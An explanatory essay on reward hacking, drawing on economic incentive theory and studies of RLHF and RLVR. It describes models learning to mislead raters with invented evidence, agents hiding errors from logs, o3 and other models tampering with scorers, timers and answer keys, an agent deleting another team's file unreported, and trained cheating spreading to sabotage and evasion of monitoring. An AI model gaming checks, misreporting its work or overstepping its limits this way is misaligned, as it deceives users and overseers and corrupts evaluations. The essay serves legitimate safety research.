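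Economists have long studied agents who can influence the evidence of their own performance. Suppose the lift owner judges her technician by the report he writes after each visit. He can improve the report by servicing the lift better or by making it sound more impressive. Let the apparent quality of his work be $e+m$, where $e$ is real work and $m$ is polish. Polish costs him $m^2/2$. If each unit of apparent quality earns him $a$ in future business, he adds polish until $m=a$.

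An experienced owner expects this, so she subtracts $a$ from every report and judges his work correctly. He still has to keep polishing his reports, because she would subtract $a$ from an unpolished one too and underrate him. He therefore wastes effort worth $a^2/2$ on every visit without misleading her. Economists call this *signal jamming*. They call a similar waste inside organisations *influence activities*, where employees spend working hours trying to sway a superior's decisions, such as whom to promote.

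The principal can be worse off in RLHF. The owner corrects for polish because she knows how technicians behave, but a rater seldom knows how training has changed the policy she is judging. A reward model trained on her earlier choices also cannot adjust until someone retrains it. Polish can therefore increase the reward without anyone correcting for it.

### A test with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training can make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what raters approved with what was correct.

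The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' judgements at 0.59,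 close to the 0.63 between one rater and another, while true correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and asked people to judge answers from before and after training. In the reading task, 35 raters (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

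| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. In its account of the experiment, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies respond to rewards, reports a drop of 1.8 points with the general reward. The paper describes the policy as leaping to a new, persuasive style, but comparing two versions cannot show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

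The last row of the table gives the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on questions that both versions got wrong. Their abstract reports that it rose by "24.1%" for reading and "18.3%" for programming. These figures are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases.

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points while their approval rate rose by 6.0, so they must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

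Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. Raters also tried at least as hard on the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

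### How wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-defeating. They might start by supporting one choice and end by supporting the other, or cite invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the arguments were more consistent. The model still invented evidence, but that evidence was relevant and sometimes included impressive statistics. It also quoted selectively from the passage, which could mislead even raters who checked the quotations.

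Wrong programs became harder to catch because they had more complicated structures and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of those tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, a rater recognized that the original model's program was wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

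Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than chance. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Success at detecting planted faults may therefore not carry over to faults that arise in ordinary training.

### Did the training set-up cause the result?

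Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the set-up may explain much of the result. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage when scoring an answer. The models could therefore score how plausible an argument sounded, but could not check it against the text.

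The policy also had too little information, because during training it received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened ones in the training set as lacking the information needed to answer the question. In their rerun of the original experiment, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Since the policy could seldom work out the right answer, it had almost no way to raise its score except by arguing more persuasively.

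They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which could process such long texts. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

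Chandna and colleagues conclude that the reward hacking disappeared, even with the shortened passages, but they count only cases in which the proxy reward rises and accuracy falls. Under the broader definition, a policy whose score rises while its accuracy stays near chance is still hacking its reward. They also did not repeat the human study, so the improved model's arguments for the 28% of questions it still got wrong might be just as convincing as before.

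In a reply published with the critique, Wen and his co-authors say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a rater with no time to check a long text. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that developers with less computing power than the leading companies may face the same limits. The first point is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since real raters do skip checking, but it does not justify hiding the passage from the policy, which made honest success almost impossible. The original paper also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning these choices. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique complained that later papers had cited the experiment as a natural example of misalignment.

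The programming result is less vulnerable to these objections. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the experiment only imitates RLHF, because its reward was a pair of tests rather than a model of human preferences.

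The time limits probably affected how many errors the raters caught, but they are not why the reading policy became persuasive. The three-minute limit applied only to the final evaluation, and the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time allowed or the raters' expertise, so their results do not show how much it would help to give raters more time or to use more skilled raters.

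Together, the two studies suggest that the outcome depends on whether it is easier to earn reward by being right or by seeming right. Training improved only the argument when the policy could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it, but it improved accuracy when both had the passage. Ordinary RLHF includes both kinds of question, and the first kind is likely to be more common where the work is too difficult for both the model and its raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

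### Raters who see only part of the work

With more time, the raters in the reading task could have found the errors in the passage. But sometimes the rater has no access to the evidence. For example, an assistant that works on a computer may run hundreds of commands and leave only a log, which may not record everything that went wrong.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees an observation, such as a log, and scores it at the average value of the outcomes that might have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This score is the outcome's apparent value, which can differ from its true value. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero otherwise.

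Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with an alternative, which in their main result is the truly best policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent value.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average true value.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification corrects a rater who thinks too little of the work, but the correction can take more effort than it is worth. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning what to do next. Describing the work for the full hour would give the adviser a more accurate picture but leave no time for planning.

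They prove that if RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one, that policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same outcome always produces the same observation. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for its average overestimation and underestimation errors. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

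The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be higher. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

In the simplest example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip for computation. The driver is worth 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also use a setting that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose a hidden failure is 1 point worse for the user than a visible one, and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

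If the CUDA installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the log shows the driver and nothing about CUDA. Suppose the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried to install CUDA, which has a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, which has a total of −5. She gives the log a score of −2, the average of the two. A visible failure has a total of −4, so hiding the failure raises the rater's score by 2 points while making the actual outcome 1 point worse.

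| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after installing the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, which is a case of deceptive inflation. This would not happen if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six, because hiding errors would then look worse to her than logging them.

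But a rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver, which has a value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure would score this at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the result has an average value of −2.5, and the rater scores it accurately. RLHF therefore selects the policy of trying the installation, even though it will probably fail, because the log shows the rater what happened, an error called overjustification.

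Lang and colleagues confirmed these predictions with simulated raters in the same small examples. They did not test people or language models, so their results show how such failures can arise but not how common they are.

### Why more comparisons do not correct the rater

More comparisons average out raters' random errors but not their consistent ones. In the first CUDA example, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 88% of the time. If she could inspect the computer, she would prefer it only 27% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the observed share would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 88%, and with 10,000 it would be within about 0.3, so collecting more data does not move the estimate towards 27%. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. The same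 applies to direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same choices.

Hiring more raters helps only if most of them would judge the item correctly. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of approving a particular wrong answer, independently of the others. A majority of three raters would approve it 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. If each rater's chance were 60%, adding raters would make the error more likely, from 65% with three raters to about 98% with 101.

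Knowing what raters believe can help. If the developer knew how likely the rater considered each explanation of a log, she could look for true values that would account for the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

In the first CUDA example, the rater's choices could not show how much she valued each kind of success, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the setting that hides errors. Suppose she thinks the two kinds are equally likely. Her choices then depend only on their average value, which is 10. They would be the same if success were worth 0 without the setting and 20 with it, so no number of comparisons between logs could rule those values out. A developer who inferred them would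 train the assistant to use the setting.

The developer needs information to distinguish outcomes that look alike to the rater. In the CUDA example, she could check whether the software runs and which commands the assistant used. For the reading task, she could give the judge the passage and enough time to use it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on complete observation, which take more resources to collect, with many based on partial observation.

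Suppose raters inspect the computer after some of the hidden failures and score those at −5, but score the rest at −2 as before. If the developer trains on the plain average, hiding a failure scores worse than logging it only when raters inspect more than two thirds of the hidden failures. She could rely on far fewer inspections if she used them to estimate how much raters overvalue logs that omit failures, then corrected the other scores.

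The rater could also ask the policy about facts she cannot see, such as whether the installation failed. This would help only if she could rely on the reply, and Lang and colleagues note that finding out what a model knows is an unsolved problem. If she cannot check the replies either, training on her approval could make them more convincing too.

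## Does the gap close when tests replace human judgement?

If a program can test whether an answer works, the developer no longer depends on a rater's ability to judge it. Developers now train models on many such rewards. They run code against unit tests, which compare its output on chosen inputs with the expected output, and they check answers to mathematics problems against known solutions. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, many of the recent gains in models' reasoning came from it.

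An automatic check costs little per answer, and length, confidence or flattery are much less likely to affect its result. For example, a check on arithmetic rejects a wrong sum however politely the model explains it. The check also applies the same rule to answers unlike any the developer has seen, whereas a reward model has to extrapolate. A check removes two of the three links between the developer's intent and the model's behaviour, the rater and the learned reward model, but somebody still has to write the check.

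### Passing the tests and solving the task

A check is an incomplete contract because it rewards any output that passes. Wang and colleagues observe that RLVR's signals are narrow, although people often assume that their objectivity makes RLVR resistant to reward hacking. The signals depend only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument receive the same reward if they end in the same number.

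Getting the right answer for the wrong reason is an old problem in machine learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar sources.

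Tests of code can also miss ordinary mistakes. A program that fails on 2% of inputs has an even chance of passing 34 randomly chosen tests. Other faults, such as code that nobody else can maintain, are not covered by the tests at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only free space would have given the agent a perfect score.

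The harm from an incomplete check depends partly on how hard the task is. Suppose that passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, that correct answers always pass, and that there is also an exploit that passes without solving the task. Let $a$ be the reference policy's probability of solving the task and $h$ its probability of using the exploit. Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies both by the same factor, so the exploit's share of passing answers remains

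$$\frac{h}{a+h}$$

however hard the developer optimises. The table shows the result for $\beta=0.2$.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before training | 20% | 0.1% |
| Exploited before training | 1% | 1% |
| Solved after training | 93% | 5.7% |
| Exploited after training | 4.6% | 57% |
| Pass rate after training | 97.5% | 62% |

Training increases the share of correct answers in both cases. With a reward of this form, it can never reduce that share, because no answer's probability grows by a larger factor than a correct answer's. In this respect a pass-fail check is safer than a reward model that scores some bad answers above good ones. But a developer who looked only at the pass rate for the harder task would think the model solved it 62% of the time, when the true figure is below 6%. An exploit can also do more damage than an answer that fails the check, because people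 tend to rely on work that has passed.

Real training can do worse than this ideal because it learns only from answers that the policy produces. In 100 attempts at the harder task, the policy has a 63% chance of producing at least one exploit but only a 10% chance of producing a solution. It may therefore settle on the exploit before it finds a solution.

### Gaming the scorer or interfering with it

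An agent games a fixed scorer when it gets credit for bad work while the scorer works as designed, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. It interferes with the scorer when it changes what the scorer measures or reports, for example by altering the scorer's clock or forcing it to return full marks. The lift technician who signs a service sheet after a careless visit is gaming the owner's measure. He would be interfering with the measure if he reset the counter that records breakdowns. Looking up a hidden answer key falls between the two, because it leaves the scorer intact but makes the score meaningless.

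The formula for the optimal policy treats stored answers and overwritten test results alike, because it depends only on the score a response receives. The difference matters to the developer, because adding tests makes stored answers less useful but does not stop an agent that can overwrite the result.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield associated this sort of interference with strongly strategic systems. Evaluators now see models tamper with scorers fairly often, but this doesn't show that the models have wider plans, such as protecting a reward function from change. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked.

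### o3 and the user's intent

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without help, documented both gaming and interference in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers RE-Bench, a set of difficult research engineering problems, and HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks. The table gives METR's counts for a pre-release version of o3 on the tasks where it found hacking.

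| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Kind of exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a training script (RE-Bench) | 21 of 21 | Storing an answer worked out in advance |
| Building a system to solve contest problems (RE-Bench) | 12 of 28 | Forcing a perfect score, or looking for leaked solutions |
| Speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip (RE-Bench) | 6 of 24 | Altering the timer, or copying the scorer's answer |
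| All RE-Bench tasks | 39 of 128 (30.4%) | |
| Hiding data in a list of numbers (HCAST) | 6 of 18 | Carrying the data outside the numbers |
| Recovering files (HCAST) | 2 of 6 | Ignoring the code the task supplied |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) | |

METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn o3's attention to that possibility. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model in a different software set-up. The data can't separate these explanations.

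The counts are probably too low. On RE-Bench, METR looked first for suspiciously high scores and examined every run only on the three tasks where it had found cheating that way, so it would have missed failed attempts to cheat on the other tasks. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on the same runs by an earlier Claude model, each found cheating that the other missed, and only two of the five cases were caught by both.

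It is sometimes debatable whether a model's behaviour counts as reward hacking. On the contest task, o3 often searched for answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted these searches because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

METR also asked o3 whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted. When asked ten times after one exploit, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its actions did fit the user's intention. A lack of understanding doesn't explain an exploit when the model can correctly state the intention it has just acted against. It could explain the behaviour of the boat that circled for points, which had no concept of a race.

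The answers are weaker evidence about why o3 cheated. A model may recognise a violation when asked about it, even if it did not consider it while working. METR accepts that models may also treat its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. To test this, it added instructions to the task on which o3 cheated most. Without them, o3 planned to cheat in its first response in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was 95% when METR asked for methods the designer probably intended, 80% when it said not to cheat, and 70% both when it said not to reward hack and when it said that scientists would use the code in Alzheimer's research. With only 20 runs per instruction, differences of 10 points could easily be chance, but cheating remained common under every instruction.

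METR had paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores. It knew of only one case of a person cheating as the models did, although a few had used simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late. Self-interest therefore explains little here, because the people had more to gain from cheating than o3 did. METR points out that its tests give a model no reward, so the cheating is evidence of what the model learned in training, presumably on similar tasks.

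A year later, models were less likely to call such behaviour wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks, where they had to break into simulated systems while staying within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often took the forbidden step without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI says some models may have misunderstood the rules, which is more plausible on tasks that require hacking. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

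### One model with three time horizons

METR (2026) measured the gap between a score and the work behind it unusually directly. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

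| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the evaluator excludes those runs. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so changing a few results on long tasks can change it a lot. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it had no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

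The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. An evaluator who trusted the scores would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle projects lasting many weeks, but the runs in which it followed the rules supported a horizon of one to two working days. The lower figure is the better guide to what a user would have received, though it may understate what the model could do, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had not found a way to cheat. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of capability, and judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

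METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The result is therefore best read as a measure of how far cheating can distort one set of tests, and the ratio of 24 may not hold elsewhere.

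Rogero cites a similar comparison by Cursor, which makes coding software. Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

### How often current models cheat

Developers now publish rates of reward hacking when they release models. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target, and published the results with the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

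Several outside organisations also compare models. AISI counted attempts to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder gives the rate for each model. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the CheatBench benchmark. Gray Swan, a security company, runs models through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, crossing forbidden boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results from December 2026.

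| Test | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview 37.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 45.0% |
| OpenAI, exceeding the authorised target | GPT-6 Astra 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol 48% |
| AISI, cybersecurity tasks | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% |
| CheatBench | Claude Opus 5.5 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 39% | Grok 78%, Gemini and DeepSeek 75% |
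| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, Grok 4.7 50.9% |

A rate describes a model's behaviour on a particular test. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its target in 48% of OpenAI's cases, which OpenAI ran without the released product's safeguards, but attempted to cheat in only 12.6% of AISI's runs. Rates on impossible tasks are especially hard to apply to ordinary work because an honest agent cannot pass. In the formula above, $a$ is zero and every passing answer is an exploit. Such a test shows whether a model will admit that it can't solve the task, but it is weak evidence of how often the model cheats when it could succeed honestly.

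The rates within a single test are easier to interpret, and they differ greatly between developers. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating among the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested, and concluded that training methods have a large influence. Rogero's survey of other benchmarks is also mixed: two showed more cheating by more capable models, with one developer's models as an exception in each case, and another showed less. These rates therefore don't clearly support Wang and Huang's conjecture that stronger agents will degrade their own evaluation, and none of the tests isolates the effect of adding tools. Task difficulty has a more consistent effect. Rogero reports Thaman's finding that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions, as the formula would predict.

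Instructions not to hack now seem to work better on some models than they did on o3. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview such an instruction, its hacking rate on the impossible coding problems fell from 37.5% to 20.0%. The same kind of instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's rate on those problems from 45.0% to 37.5%, but its rate on impossible computer-use tasks rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

The zero for GPT-6 Astra is encouraging but hard to interpret. A model that never misbehaves in 100 independent trials could plausibly still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and advises considering the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise a test. METR had raised the same concern after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that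 the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI caught it, and said that a sharp fall in visible misconduct could mean that later models had learned to avoid detection.

Agents also cheat outside tests. Rogero reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found high rates of both. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. These figures matter more to a user than scores on impossible puzzles, although one model's judgement that another exaggerated is an imperfect measure.

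### Does learned gaming spread?

A model that cheats on a few badly designed tests may also cheat elsewhere, which makes the habit harder for a developer to tolerate. METR argued in 2025 that if some training tasks reward exploits, a model that always respects the developer's intentions earns less reward on them than one that doesn't, so training selects against the model the developer would prefer. Wang and colleagues add that practice with exploits can teach a general strategy of treating the evaluator as something separate from the task.

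Anthropic tested this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers taught a model ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. They also tested the model for other misconduct. Rogero summarises the main result as a drastic increase in deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

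Anthropic then tried to repair the model with RLHF. The misconduct disappeared from casual chats but remained in more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the repair had worked.

The researchers could largely prevent the spread by explicitly telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model could still cheat and earn reward for it, but it was now following instructions. Rogero calls this a more successful mitigation than the others he reviews, but adds that nobody fully understands why it works and that later research has found gaps in it.

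A simple model shows how these three results could fit together. Suppose each kind of behaviour in each setting has a direction in the network's parameters, and training that moves the network along one direction also moves it along any that overlap. If training raises the log-odds of cheating by $c$, it raises the log-odds of another behaviour by $kc$, where $k$ is the overlap between the two. With $c=6$ and an overlap of 0.5, training on exploits raises sabotage from 1% to 17%, although nobody rewarded sabotage. Giving the network permission to cheat would make the exploit more like ordinary obedience and so reduce its overlap with sabotage. If the overlap fell to 0.1, sabotage would rise to only 1.8%.

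The same reasoning applies to the repair. If RLHF lowers the log-odds of misconduct in chats by 3, and chats overlap with long technical tasks by 0.2, sabotage in those tasks falls only from 17% to 10%. These numbers are invented, and real networks are more complicated, but the example shows that the way training generalises can cause misconduct to spread and the repair to be incomplete, without the model planning either.

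### How far the Anthropic result reaches

The seeded knowledge of exploits is the study's most important limitation. In ordinary training, a model has to discover an exploit before it can earn reward from it, and it may never do so. The study therefore shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to cheating. METR's results for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol make this limitation less serious, because they suggest that capable models regularly find exploits on their own. Descriptions of exploits are also common in the text that models learn from.

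The researchers also chose tasks on which cheating worked. A developer who noticed the exploits early would repair many of those tasks, so the model would have less practice at cheating. The study comes from one company using its own models and training methods. Other developers' models may generalise differently, as the wide range of cheating rates suggests.

The strongest evidence about the cause comes from telling the model that it was allowed to cheat. The exploits still earned reward, so if that reward were enough to produce the wider misconduct, permission should have made little difference. Whether the misconduct spread seems to have depended on whether the model was breaking a rule. This fits the idea that a model learns what sort of assistant it is from its own conduct, but it also fits the simpler account of overlapping parameters.

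### What an agent without aims can acquire

Economic models of incentives usually take the agent's preferences as given. A bonus for signed service sheets changes how the technician spends his day, and the owner can undo most of the damage by cancelling the bonus. In the Anthropic study, however, a faulty reward changed how the model behaved on tasks where that reward did not apply, and removing the reward would not have restored the original model. In contract theory terms, the developer began with a moral hazard problem and created an adverse selection problem, because later tasks went to an agent with traits that nobody had chosen and that were hard to see in conversation.

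This also limits the "as if" reply to the objection that models don't want reward. Sabotaging safety research earned no reward in training, so score maximisation alone does not predict it. A developer can still assume that the model had no aims of its own when training began, but it would be unsafe to assume that the finished model has only the dispositions the reward was meant to produce.

Rogero describes an experiment that bears more directly on whether such a model aims at reward itself. Højmark and colleagues, in a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then gave it tasks where these preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as its training progressed. This result is harder than the exploits METR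 found to reconcile with Turner's view that ordinary training will not produce reward-seeking, because the model's choices changed with its beliefs about the grader's preferences. Because the researchers supplied those beliefs, the experiment does not show how often a model works out a grader's preferences and acts on them unprompted.

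## What can the principal do to narrow the gap?

A developer who cannot write a perfect reward can still train less hard against the reward she has, measure quality better, revise the reward as the model changes, or give the model principles for cases the reward does not cover. Her intent reaches the model through raters and then a reward model, and each remedy corrects errors in only part of that process. Averaging several reward models, for example, cannot correct a mistake that all the raters make.

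### Weaker incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that weak incentives can be best when a measure misses part of the work. In RLHF, a developer can weaken the incentive by using a larger KL penalty or stopping training early. Both methods reduce the reward model's influence on the policy's behaviour, so errors in the score do less damage, but neither corrects the raters or the reward model.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the effect on the true reward. If $u$ is the true reward, $r$ the proxy reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, ideal training on a given prompt changes the average true reward by

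$$\Delta u=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(u,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

The fraction is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. Training helps if this factor tends to be larger for better responses and does harm if it tends to be larger for worse ones.

In the earlier example, 45% of the model's answers are poor, 50% are good and 5% are persuasive but harmful. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

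| KL penalty strength, $\beta$ | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.84 | −0.69 |

The best penalty here is a little under 2. A developer who sets it too high misses a gain of at most 0.04, but one who sets it too low can lose more than a point.

The formula requires only responses from the reference policy, so she could estimate the last column before training. She would sample answers, ask experts to grade them, and weight each grade by $e^{r/\beta}$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated gains in learned reward this way and typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though they needed more when the penalty was weak. Rare exploits are a serious problem for this method. If one answer in 10,000 is an exploit, a sample of 1,000 will contain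 no exploits 90% of the time, yet training with $\beta=0.2$ can raise the exploit's probability to 69% if it scores two points above every other answer.

They also show why errors matter more as the penalty falls. Training on the proxy instead of the true reward multiplies a response's weight by $e^{(r-u)/\beta}$. Overrating a response by one point therefore multiplies its weight by 1.1 when $\beta$ is 10, by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by 55 when $\beta$ is 0.25. They conclude that the loss from using a proxy grows as the penalty falls, but the formula does not guarantee this. If the best response also has the highest proxy score, training on either reward selects it as the penalty approaches zero, and the loss disappears.

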